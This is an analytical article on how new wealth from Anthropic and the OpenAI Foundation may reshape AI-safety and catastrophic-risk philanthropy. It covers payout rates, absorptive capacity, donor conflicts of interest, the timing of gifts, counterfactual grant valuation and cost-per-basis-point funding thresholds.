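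Anthropic's seven founders have promised more than the company's other donors, but their promise is the least firm. All seven say they will give away 80% of their shares. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the amounts, timing or recipients.

### How much they may give each year

In May, before Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated the new giving in the widely read *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026). She counted $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion for Anthropic's founders and $60 billion for its employees. She assumed these donors would want to spend 10% of this $370 billion, or $37 billion, each year. If the companies doubled in value and the donors wanted to spend 15%, the figure would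 be around $100 billion a year. Total giving in the US is about $600 billion a year.

The estimate depends as much on the 10% annual payout rate as on the valuations. Ransohoff called that rate conservative, because foundations pay out 5–9% of their assets a year on average and donor-advised funds pay out 20–25%. But most of this money isn't in a foundation or donor-advised fund yet, and the very rich have typically given away only about 1.2% of their wealth each year. The $430 billion in the table would produce $43 billion a year at 10%, but only about $5 billion at 1.2%.

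People who have watched earlier fortunes tend to expect a result closer to the lower figure. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), by the philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global, compares the excitement with earlier hopes for the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott's donations, and predicts that this wave will also change less than people think. David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy. He still expected Anthropic's staff to keep their promises eventually.

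The historian Benjamin Soskis, who studied the foundations behind the Nunn-Lugar programme, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". But he thought people who made their money from AI might give it away faster, because they see both great promise and extreme danger in the technology. That is plausible, because someone who expects AI to transform the world within five years has little reason to set up a foundation that will last for a century.

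One early indication is the OpenAI Foundation, which pledged in March 2026 to grant $1 billion over the next year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). By early December it had approved $1 billion in eight months but paid out only several hundred million, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. Even the full $1 billion is 0.6% of its $167 billion in assets. The foundation's giving is growing fast, from about $41 million in 2025. Its first large year may therefore be a poor guide to later years, but its record does not yet support a rate of 10%.

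### How much is meant for catastrophic risk

Almost nobody has said how much of the new money will go to reducing catastrophic risk, which donors who care about catastrophes need to know. According to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), Anthropic suggested that its Public Benefit Fund might make large donations to charities or directly pay particular groups of people, such as workers affected by AI.

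The company's existing commitments have similar aims. Canelakes lists $200 million for research and action on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career people at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. None of this $400 million is aimed at catastrophic risk.

The OpenAI Foundation has named catastrophic risks among its priorities, but it has given little money to reducing them in the past. Its $7.6 million of grants in 2024 included $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for research at Berkeley on controlling superintelligent AI, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2025, $40.5 million of its $41 million in grants went to community organisations.

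The OpenAI Foundation's plans for 2026 are larger and more mixed. Zaremba wrote that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. This programme covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, AI model safety and AI's effects on young people. The first three include catastrophic risks, but the fourth mostly doesn't. If all $130 million counted as catastrophic risk funding, it would equal 17–29% of AI safety philanthropy in 2024. The foundation has also announced $100 million for research on diseases such as Alzheimer's. In October it added $50 million for 163 local nonprofits working in community services, arts or journalism, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). It is unclear how much of the $1 billion it had approved by December went to AI resilience.

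Giving by Anthropic's employees is even harder to predict. Many have links to effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good per dollar. Its members give to AI safety, but also to malaria prevention and animal welfare. Charities in all these fields are courting the new donors.

With so little known, the best one can do is see how the total depends on the yearly rate of giving and the share that goes to catastrophic risk:

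| Share for catastrophic risk | If donors give 1.2% of $430 billion a year | If they give 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $52 million | $430 million |
| 5% | $258 million | $2.15 billion |
| 20% | $1.03 billion | $8.6 billion |

The largest figure is more than 160 times the smallest. Suppose all the new money went to AI safety, on top of $600 million a year from existing donors, and every donor chose from the same list of projects. With logarithmic returns, the smallest amount would lower the value of the next dollar by about 8%, and the largest by about 93%. A donor who treats AI safety funding as already abundant is assuming a figure near the bottom right of the table, but the evidence so far fits the left-hand column better.

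### Whether the field could use the money

The logarithmic rule could also overstate the benefit of a sudden increase in funding, because it doesn't account for how fast people can spend the money. A field's absorptive capacity is how much more money its people and organisations can spend well in a given period. If donors offer more than that, the extra money sits in an account or pays for bad projects.

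Ransohoff thought the main shortage would be of organisations. She calculated that $50 billion a year would pay for 67 funders the size of Coefficient Giving, or 5,000 think tanks the size of the Institute for Progress, which spends about $10 million a year. She accepted that American charities as a whole could probably spend another $50 billion without much trouble, but doubted whether these donors would find $50 billion of work they wanted to fund.

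Some of her readers thought she had overlooked existing charities. One pointed out that $50 billion would be enough to give $250,000 each to 200,000 charities, about one in eight of those in the US. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, replied in more detail in a series of articles, *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026). Two of its researchers suggested that new donors could spend tens of billions on proven ways of helping people, such as malaria nets and treatment for severely malnourished children.

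GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has arranged a larger supply of mobile phones so that it can pay many more people, according to KSL. That helps a donor who wants to reduce poverty, but an AI safety group can't expand the same way because it can't order a larger supply of experienced researchers.

The best evidence on AI safety comes from Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, which made about $40 million of grants in 2024 and more than $140 million in 2025, after roughly tripling its staff. One of its grantmakers wrote that the spread of impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If returns were logarithmic, spending 3.5 times as much on the same list of projects should have cut the value of the last dollar by about 70%. The simplest explanation is that good projects had gone unfunded because the team had too few staff to review their applications. However, the team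 was judging its own grants before most had produced results, so it could easily have missed a modest decline in impact per dollar.

Even after this growth, the team had only three people investigating grants, or about $47 million per person. The team said its lack of time often held it back. A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker recalled proposals that looked good enough to fund but were rejected or waited too long because nobody had time to assess them properly. Coefficient Giving had also struggled to hire qualified senior staff. One estimate put the number of people seriously evaluating AI safety grants worldwide at only 30 to 60.

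Donors can probably fix this shortage within a few years. If 30 to 60 people each handled $47 million a year, they could distribute $1.4–2.8 billion annually, several times what philanthropists spent on AI safety in 2024. Distributing $4.3 billion a year, a tenth of the highest estimate of yearly giving from the $430 billion, would take about 90 people, far fewer than the number of lawyers at a large law firm. Finding enough for them to fund is harder, since $4.3 billion would pay for 430 organisations the size of the Institute for Progress.

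Rejected applications suggest that some good work is going unfunded, but not billions of dollars' worth. The UK's Alignment Project, one of the field's larger funding rounds, turned down 41 of its shortlisted proposals. At the project's average grant size, one donor could have funded all 41 for about £18 million ($25 million), less than 0.01% of the new fortunes. This doesn't capture all the unmet demand, because other funders also narrowly reject proposals and people apply for more when they think the money exists.

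Biosecurity could absorb much more money, because much of the work is buying things. The national pathogen-monitoring network in Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about $12 billion a year. Zaremba lists protective equipment, air cleaning and medicines among the defences the OpenAI Foundation wants to strengthen. A donor could stockpile masks for hospital workers without first finding hundreds of talented researchers, although a government might then decide it no longer had to buy them.

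Another article from the Center for Global Development suggested that donors could spend large sums with few grantmakers by making a legally binding promise to pay for a breakthrough, such as a vaccine that companies wouldn't otherwise find profitable to develop. A donor might promise $2 billion for a drug that works against a whole family of viruses, and pay only if someone produced it. Such a contract is much harder to write for AI safety, because there is no agreed test for whether a method would keep a superintelligent system under control.

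Expanding before the money arrives is also risky. Some people left their jobs to start AI safety groups because they expected money from FTX's Future Fund. After FTX collapsed, the new groups had to compete with existing ones for the remaining donations. Anthropic sells a real product, so its staff's wealth is much more secure, and courts are unlikely to claw back donations made from it the way they did after FTX's fraud. But Anthropic's share price could still fall by half, and a charity that hires 50 people because it expects Anthropic money in 2027 may have to lay them off in 2028.

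### Work that the new money may not reach

A large total would lower the value of every donor's gift only if the money could go to every kind of work, and much of it probably can't.

An Anthropic employee who funds a campaign to halt AI development is working against the source of her own wealth. Transformer judged that critics of the industry such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which want AI development to stop, were unlikely to receive much from sales of Anthropic shares. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and co-founded Open Philanthropy, had argued for helping companies reduce risk in ways that don't slow them down. He may well be right about what works, but his conclusion also suits people who own shares in an AI company.

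The conflict is clearest for a fund that keeps its shares. If a new law lowered Anthropic's value by 10%, the Public Benefit Fund would lose about $7.4 billion. If the fund gave $10 million to a campaign that raised the law's chance of passing by one percentage point, the expected loss on its shares would be $74 million, over seven times the grant. Managers who cared enough about the risk could accept this loss, but they would have an unusually strong financial incentive to doubt that the law was a good idea. The OpenAI Foundation faces the same problem.

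Donors can reduce the conflict by selling their shares before they choose what to fund, although their friends and former colleagues will still work at the company. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Good Ventures, invested early in Anthropic. According to KSL, a spokesperson told the New York Times that the couple had moved this stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. That weakens the accusation that Coefficient Giving rejects Anthropic's critics for the sake of its funders' personal wealth, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of bias.

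Some evaluators would be offered this money but would have to refuse it. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and that in practice it has generally been stricter than that. Under Anthropic's safety policy, its outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the kind of nonprofit that might do those reviews. Transformer also found that Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, and that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had published no policy on gifts from developers' staff.

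The new money could still help evaluators indirectly. If Anthropic employees pay for $50 million of research into how AI models work that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have funded, Coefficient Giving can offer the money to evaluators instead. This works only if Coefficient Giving notices the change and evaluators will accept more from it, and many groups limit how much of their income comes from one funder. Independent evaluation will therefore probably remain shorter of money than technical research, but by less than evaluators' rules on donations would suggest.

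Advocacy is harder to fund this way. Private foundations owe a tax on lobbying, and most donor-advised funds can't easily support groups that can lobby without limit. Employees who have pledged money to ordinary charities can't simply redirect it to such a group later. Some writers therefore advise individual donors to stop giving to AI safety research and fund advocacy instead.

One writer compared the more than $100 million that the AI industry spent on lobbying the US government in 2025 with the $310,000 spent by the largest AI safety lobbying group. She also found only three policy grants among the 158 from that year that Coefficient Giving featured. A reader named several more, each worth over $1 million, so her count was much too low. Another reader objected to dividing groups by tax status, because some ordinary charities also campaign on AI risk and they were short of money too. A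 third, with more than five years' experience of lobbying and advocacy, had looked for work in AI safety for months and seen one or two suitable jobs. This is a single case, but it suggests that advocacy groups don't have enough money to hire people, while research funders have money but too few people to spend it.

The comparison with industry quickly became outdated. Public First Action alone had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026. Moderate AI safety rules now have wealthy backers, but campaigns those backers dislike, such as those for a halt to AI development, are still much more likely to be short of money. Whether more money for those campaigns would reduce risk depends on whether they can win and how much their opponents would spend in response.

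### Giving before the money arrives

Most of the new donors can't give much before spring 2027, and their grants may take months longer to reach anyone. A donor who already has cash might therefore do more by giving it before the new money arrives. Jeff Kaufman, who directs the pandemic-detection project SecureBio Detection, made this argument in December 2025 and, according to Transformer, expected it to affect his own donations.

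Suppose a charity will receive $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year, and Kaufman has $200,000 to give. If he gives it all now, the charity has $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If he gives half in each year, it has $1.1 million and $10.1 million. The second $100,000 raises the charity's budget by 9% if he gives it this year, but by only 1% if he gives it next year. With logarithmic returns, that $100,000 does almost nine times as much good this year as next. No ordinary investment could grow enough in a year to make up the difference.

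Kaufman was most interested in gifts that would help organisations prepare to use the later money well, because he knew from running his own project that growth takes time. Training grantmakers is one example. Suppose it costs $300,000 to train one more grantmaker, who then chooses $47 million of grants a year. If her choices are 5% better than what donors would have funded without her, she adds as much value in her first year as another $2.35 million of grants.

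A dollar can be worth more now than next year even when it is quite uncertain whether the new money will come. If the charity is equally likely to get $10 million next year or still get $1 million, a dollar next year is worth on average 55% as much as a dollar now. Waiting becomes attractive only if funding might fall. If there were a 25% chance that the charity's income would drop to $250,000 and a 75% chance that it would rise to $10 million, a dollar next year would be worth slightly more than a dollar now, because it would be worth four times as much after the drop. Income could drop like this if a crash in technology shares hurt old and new donors at once, so a charity that depends on such donors has good reason to keep a reserve.

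Kaufman's example treats other donors' plans as fixed, but some donors can also change when they give. The economist Philip Trammell has modelled funders who want to buy the same public good but differ in how patient they are. In a small version of this model, two funders each have $60 million to spend on AI safety over two years, with logarithmic returns in each year. The patient funder values progress equally in both years, so she wants their combined $120 million split evenly between them. The impatient funder gives next year's progress half as much weight, so he wants to spend $80 million this year and $40 million next year.

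1. At first, each divides their own money in the proportions they want for the total. The impatient funder plans to spend $40 million this year and $20 million next year, and the patient one plans $30 million in each. Together they would spend $70 million and then $50 million.
2. The patient funder thinks this is too much too soon, so she moves $10 million of her own money to next year. The total is now $60 million in each year.
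3. The impatient funder thinks that too little will happen this year, so he brings forward all of his remaining $20 million. The total becomes $80 million and then $40 million.
4. The patient funder moves her last $20 million to next year. The total returns to $60 million in each year, and the impatient funder has no more money to bring forward.

The impatient funder ends up paying for all the current spending and the patient one for all the later spending, although both wanted some spending in each year. Interest on savings wouldn't change this split, because with logarithmic returns it raises the value of all saved money by the same proportion.

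The result depends on who is richer. If the impatient funder has $90 million and the patient one has $30 million, the impatient funder gets the split he wants between this year and next by spending $80 million now and saving $10 million. If the patient funder then receives another $3 million and saves it, the impatient funder saves $2 million less, so next year's spending rises by only $1 million. This is Warr's neutrality again, with the money moving between years instead of between donors.

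Anthropic's restrictions on selling shares make its employees wait to give, as patient funders would, however urgent they think the danger is. Spending this year may therefore be lower than they would like. If so, a small donor should give now whether or not she is patient, because the locked-up shares already provide more for later years than she would have chosen to save.

Coefficient Giving could undo some of her effect by saving more of its own money for later if it saw other donors rushing to give before the spring. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that it wanted to spend faster, partly because it expected the field to have much more money in future. If it finds the staff and does spend faster, it will fund some of the early opportunities that Kaufman hoped other donors would take.

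## Calculating what an extra philanthropic dollar is worth

A donor can't be sure how Coefficient Giving, an AI company or a government will respond to her gift, but she can find out which of her guesses affect her choice. Suppose she has $1 million and is comparing three grants. Their benefits are measured in units, where one unit is the risk reduction that $1 of good safety research achieves. All the inputs, including those in the tables, are illustrative and aren't estimates of real grants.

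### Research, evaluation or advocacy

The donor could fund research that an AI company would partly have done itself. Each dollar buys 1 unit of research, but the company cuts 80 cents of equally useful work in response:

research grant: 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 units per dollar

She could instead support an independent evaluator that can't take money from AI companies. No company withdraws anything, but other philanthropists withdraw 30 cents from the evaluator for each dollar she gives, and spend it on nothing useful:

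evaluator grant: 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 units per dollar

Or she could pay for advocacy that adds a 2% chance of moving $200 million of public money, with each public dollar worth 0.1 units. Per dollar of her $1 million, that gives:

advocacy grant: 2% × 200 × 0.1 = 0.4 units per dollar

The advocacy has a leverage of 4, because it moves $4 million on average, but it still achieves less than the evaluator. It overtakes the evaluator if the chance is 3.5%. At 5%, it is worth 1.0 units per dollar, the most of the three.

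The 0.1 has to be a gain over whatever the public money did before. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual* (abrahamrowe, 2025) makes this point about donor advisers. An adviser who moves $1 million from work that does 95 units of good per dollar to work that does 105 does as much good as one who moves it from useless work to work that does 10. Budgets that achieve almost nothing are much easier to find. However, a fundraiser with ten years' experience replied that donors with no existing interest in a cause rarely change their giving, so a larger gain per dollar may come with a smaller chance of success.

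### Which guesses change the ranking

The evaluator comes first, advocacy second and research last. Changing one input at a time shows how far each guess has to be wrong before that order changes:

| Input | Illustrative value | Where the ranking changes |
|---|---|---|
| Company's cut per dollar of research | 80 cents | Below 60 cents, research beats advocacy; below 30 cents, it also beats the evaluator |
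| Value of a dollar of the company's lost work | 1 | Below 0.75, research beats advocacy; below 0.38, it also beats the evaluator |
| Withdrawal by other philanthropists | 30 cents | Above 60 cents, the evaluator falls behind advocacy; above 80 cents, behind research too |
| Value of a dollar of the evaluator's work | 1 | Below 0.57, the evaluator falls behind advocacy; below 0.29, behind research too |
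| Added chance that advocacy succeeds | 2% | Above 3.5%, advocacy beats the evaluator; below 1%, it falls behind research |
| Public money moved | $200 million | Above $350 million, advocacy beats the evaluator; below $100 million, it falls behind research |
| Gain per public dollar | 0.1 | Above 0.175, advocacy beats the evaluator; below 0.05, it falls behind research |

The company's cut could easily be smaller than 80 cents. If the company cut about 46 cents per dollar, as governments did in response to health aid, the research grant would be worth 0.54, which is more than advocacy but still less than funding the evaluator.

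The estimate for advocacy is the least certain because it is the product of three guesses. If each guess is double the true value, the grant is worth only 0.05, and if each is half the true value, it is worth 3.2, more than four times as much as the evaluator grant.

The example also favors advocacy because it assumes that neither other donors nor companies respond. If other donors also withdrew 30 cents per dollar from the advocacy group, the grant would be worth 0.28 and would need a 5% chance of success to match the evaluator. If companies lobbied against it and halved the chance of success, the grant would be worth no more than the research.

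Another difficulty is that some dollars achieve more than others. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, object that the usual ways of assessing charities depend on an often false assumption about how benefits grow with spending. Suppose the evaluator needs $3 million to hire a team and can do nothing with less. The donor's $1 million makes the whole $3 million useful if other donors have already promised $2 million, but it achieves nothing if nobody else is willing to give.

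### What displaced money does next

The evaluator calculation treats the 30 cents that other philanthropists withdraw as wasted. That is usually too pessimistic, since a foundation that withdraws from one project normally funds another. The full calculation is:

value per dollar = direct effect − displaced money × (value of the lost work − value of the money's new use)

If the other philanthropists move their 30 cents to projects worth 0.9 units per dollar, the evaluator grant is worth 1 − 0.3 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.97. The correction is larger for the research grant because it displaces more money:

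| Value of each displaced dollar's new use | Research grant | Evaluator grant | Chance at which advocacy matches the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0 | 0.63 | 3.1% |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 4.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 4.9% |

The value of a donation can therefore depend more on which funder withdraws than on how much it withdraws. If a foundation would have paid for 80% of the research, the donor loses very little by funding it first, because the foundation can spend its money on other good projects. If an AI company would have paid, it will probably spend the savings on the rest of its business, where the money may do nothing for safety or make it slightly worse.

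GiveWell, which recommends charities in global health, makes this correction when it decides what to fund. Its paper *The fungibility question* (2024) uses the example of medicine that protects children from malaria during the rainy season. GiveWell estimated that if it didn't pay for the medicine, there was a 20% chance that another large malaria funder would do so in Sokoto, Nigeria, and a 65% chance in Togo. If GiveWell did pay, it thought those funders' money would do about 14% as much good elsewhere. A GiveWell dollar is then worth 0.83 of its direct effect in Sokoto and 0.44 in Togo. If GiveWell had assumed that displaced money was wasted, it would have put Togo at 0.35, about a fifth too low.

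The percentages are guesses, as a GiveWell employee acknowledged when a reader asked where they came from. But GiveWell has sometimes checked what happened to programmes it turned down, and researchers could do the same for the Alignment Project's rejected proposals.

Funders who share the same goals and information should have good uses for displaced money. *Giving Multipliers*, written for Founders Pledge, models such funders as a single agent (Flynn-Do, 2022). In this model, a gift that displaces their whole grant is still worth as much as the best project they hadn't yet funded. Flynn-Do acknowledges that real funders disagree about which projects are good and don't all hear about the same ones. Still, it is reasonable to value money displaced from the few large AI safety foundations at well above zero, because they have turned down many promising proposals for lack of staff.

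Public money that a grant attracts could have been spent on something else. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) describes an imaginary charity that spends $5,000 on pills, which leads a government to spend $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives, but the government would otherwise have saved 250 with its money. In 2011, GiveWell added up everyone's costs, which gives $10 per life in this example. Later it counted only half of the government's cost, because the government's alternative was half as effective as the pill program, which gives $7.50. Since 2017 it has divided the charity's $5,000 by the 750 extra lives saved, which gives about $6.67.

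The last method best describes what the charity's donors achieve. It made one deworming charity, whose programmes relied heavily on governments and drug companies, look twice as cost-effective as when GiveWell counted all costs equally. It made a malaria net charity look 20% less cost-effective, because other funders would probably have paid for some of the nets.

### The chance that advocacy succeeds

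The 2% is the hardest number in the example to support. *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness* points out that the US car industry spent only $70 million on lobbying in 2019, about 0.01% of the value of its market. Lobbying may be very cheap for what it can achieve, but it may also fail most of the time, since car makers would presumably spend much more if another $1 million reliably moved hundreds of millions.

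Advocates' own estimates aren't much help. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, claimed in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* that $500 million a year would raise the chance of a ban from 10% to about 30%. Each $1 million of yearly spending would then add 0.2 percentage points on average for the first $50 million, and about 0.04 for the next $450 million. ControlAI said in a footnote that the probabilities were "produced mostly by gut feeling".

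Smaller steps towards a policy are easier to estimate. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* estimates such steps for 18 AI safety proposals seeking money in July 2026. For each proposal, its software forecast the chance of a specific result by the end of 2028 if a donor gave nothing, part of the money or all of it. The forecast for giving nothing allowed for other funders stepping in, so the difference between forecasts already accounts for displacement.

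FutureSearch estimated the chance that ControlAI would get 250 members of parliaments outside the US to sign its public statements at 39% without the donor's money, 54% with $250,000 and 70% with $1 million. The first $250,000 adds 15 percentage points, and the other $750,000 adds only 16. If other groups have similarly diminishing returns, a donor with $1 million might achieve more by dividing it between several of them.

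Reaching 250 signatures doesn't guarantee a budget, however. If $1 million raises the chance of reaching them by 31 percentage points, reaching them would have to raise the chance of the $200 million programme by about 6.5 points to justify the 2% in the example, or by about 11 points to match the evaluator's 3.5%.

FutureSearch sells these forecasts, and nobody can check them until the results are known. It also ran another AI forecaster on three of the proposals. For a project on proving how an AI model was trained, the two forecasters gave starting chances of 11% and 28%. That 17-point gap is larger than the 16 points that full funding was supposed to add.

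### The four views as choices of inputs

Each view changes different numbers in the example:

| View | Illustrative inputs it changes | Research | Evaluator | Advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Displaced money does work worth 0.9, and a public dollar is worth 1 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 4.0 |
| Distinct-roles | A dollar of the evaluator's work is worth 2, because nobody else can do it | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
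| Replacement | The company cuts a full dollar, and its savings do slight harm, worth −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Leverage | The chance that advocacy succeeds is 5% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

On the pooled view, advocacy has a high value because public money is as good as a donor's own, so moving $200 million of it is worth a lot. This may seem odd, since people often use that view to argue against donating. The high value holds only if the money comes from outside the pool. If the legislature takes it from other safety work worth 0.9, the value of advocacy falls back to 0.4.

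Supporters of the pooled view are pessimistic about donations for a different reason. They count more existing spending, so they think the unit itself is small, which lowers the estimated value of all three grants equally. This could persuade a donor to choose another risk, but it wouldn't change which grant she should prefer for this risk.

The other views are compatible because they concern different inputs. Someone can believe that companies would have paid for the research, that only philanthropists can support the evaluator and that advocacy has a 5% chance of success. She would then value the research grant at −0.1, the evaluator grant at 1.4 and the advocacy grant at 1.0, and advocacy would need a 7% chance of success for her to prefer it.

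### How much to pay for a lower risk

A donor who has ranked the grants still needs a threshold to decide whether any of them is good enough to fund. The threshold is the most she should pay for a given cut in existential risk. It is usually stated per basis point, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe.

Nuño Sempere reviewed ten methods for setting a funding threshold in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), which he wrote some years earlier for the charity analysts SoGive. He called randomised trials impossible. Researchers can compare deaths in villages that do and don't receive a malaria drug, but they can't create many copies of the world and fund AI safety in half of them. They could test an intermediate result, for example by comparing the careers of people who narrowly won or narrowly missed a fellowship. But most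 projects are too unusual to provide a large enough sample, and the comparison wouldn't show how much a better career reduces the risk.

Sempere considered Shapley values "even more impossible". A contributor's Shapley value is their share of the credit, calculated by averaging how much they add across every order in which the contributors could have joined. The shares always add up to the total, which prevents double counting. Sempere had recommended the method enthusiastically in *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019), but it requires knowing what every possible combination of contributors would have achieved, and 20 contributors can be combined in over a million ways.

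The answer also depends on how contributors are counted. In one of Sempere's examples, an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that bring in another 500,000. If the state counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for half of the extra vaccinations, at a cost of $0.40 per credited vaccination. If the state's same work is counted as the contributions of ten government bodies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for one-eleventh, and the cost rises to $2.20.

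Of the methods a grantmaker can use in practice, Sempere preferred estimating intermediate results and checking whether a project was clearly above or below a threshold. He was wary of copying other funders, because two funders who defer to each other may both reject a good project. He also advised against scoring projects with a checklist, since a project with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as good.

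### What the thresholds measure

Some thresholds are far too generous because they are based on what safety is worth instead of what it costs. Sempere compared this to buying headphones. A good pair was worth at least $6,000 to him, but he could get one for under $500, so paying $6,000 would have been a mistake.

*Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* shows how large the difference can be. One basis point of extinction risk is equivalent to about 800,000 of today's 8 billion lives. A good global health charity needs roughly £5,000 to save a life, and at that rate cutting the risk by one basis point is worth at least £4 billion. This figure can help a donor choose between malaria nets and AI safety, but it is a bad guide to choosing between AI safety grants, because she may find the same cut in risk for much less.

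Sempere based a stricter threshold on the money available. He assumed that donors had $3–15 billion for reducing existential risk and that the total risk was 7–30%. If spending all this money removed all the risk, donors would pay about $5.4 million per basis point, so a project that costs less per basis point is an excellent find. The threshold rises as donors get richer. Adding 5% of the $430 billion in new AI fortunes to the middle of his range would raise it to about $18 million.

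At the other extreme, Sempere imagined a project that employed 10–100 million people for 5–50 years and prevented an otherwise certain catastrophe. It would cost around $3 billion per basis point of risk removed. He thought a grant with a worse return should be rejected.

To get a benchmark between these, he estimated what AI safety research had achieved so far. He guessed that 300–10,000 people had worked on it for 3–7 years, at $70,000–150,000 a year each, and had cut existential risk by 0.01–2 percentage points. The result ranged from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduction, with a median of about $27 million.

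If the median is the cost of the good safety research in the example, the three grants cost:

research grant: $27 million / 0.2 = $135 million per basis point

evaluator grant: $27 million / 0.7 = $39 million per basis point

advocacy grant: $27 million / 0.4 = $68 million per basis point

None of them passes the $5.4 million threshold, and all of them easily pass the $3 billion one. In *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), Linch Zhang was comfortable paying about $100 million per basis point, would consider $300 million for urgent grants and leaned against $1 billion. The evaluator and advocacy would pass at $100 million, while the research would pass only if it was urgent.

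Zhang's figures are weak evidence because he worked backwards from one unnamed project that people had become more willing to fund. In 2022 he warned that the numbers weren't robust and that others might repeat them until they looked well established. Later collections of thresholds may have this problem. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* uses a median of such thresholds that works out at about $460 million per basis point, but if those thresholds influenced one another, their median isn't much better evidence than a single estimate.

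Another weakness of Sempere's benchmark is that it is an average over past work, not a marginal value. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* shows how much the two can differ. One of its models assumes that 350 people have already cut existential risk by 10 percentage points, an average of 286 in a million each. Another assumes that expanding from 350 people to 10,000 would cut it by a further 10 points, or about 10 in a million per extra person, almost 30 times less than the average in the first model.

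These uncertainties matter much more for whether a donor should fund AI safety at all than for which of the three grants she should choose. If good research costs $1.25 billion per basis point instead of $27 million, all three grants become about 46 times as expensive, but the evaluator is still the cheapest.

No organisation publishes estimates for AI safety charities that are as rigorous as GiveWell's. In replies to *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025), Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy said that the field changes too quickly for estimates to stay useful for long. Austin, who works at the funding platform Manifund, said that large grantmakers gain little from publishing their analyses and expose themselves to criticism. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda suggested estimating what an extra $1 million would achieve under several sets of assumptions. A donor who thinks a company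 would cut 30 cents instead of 80 could then change only that number.
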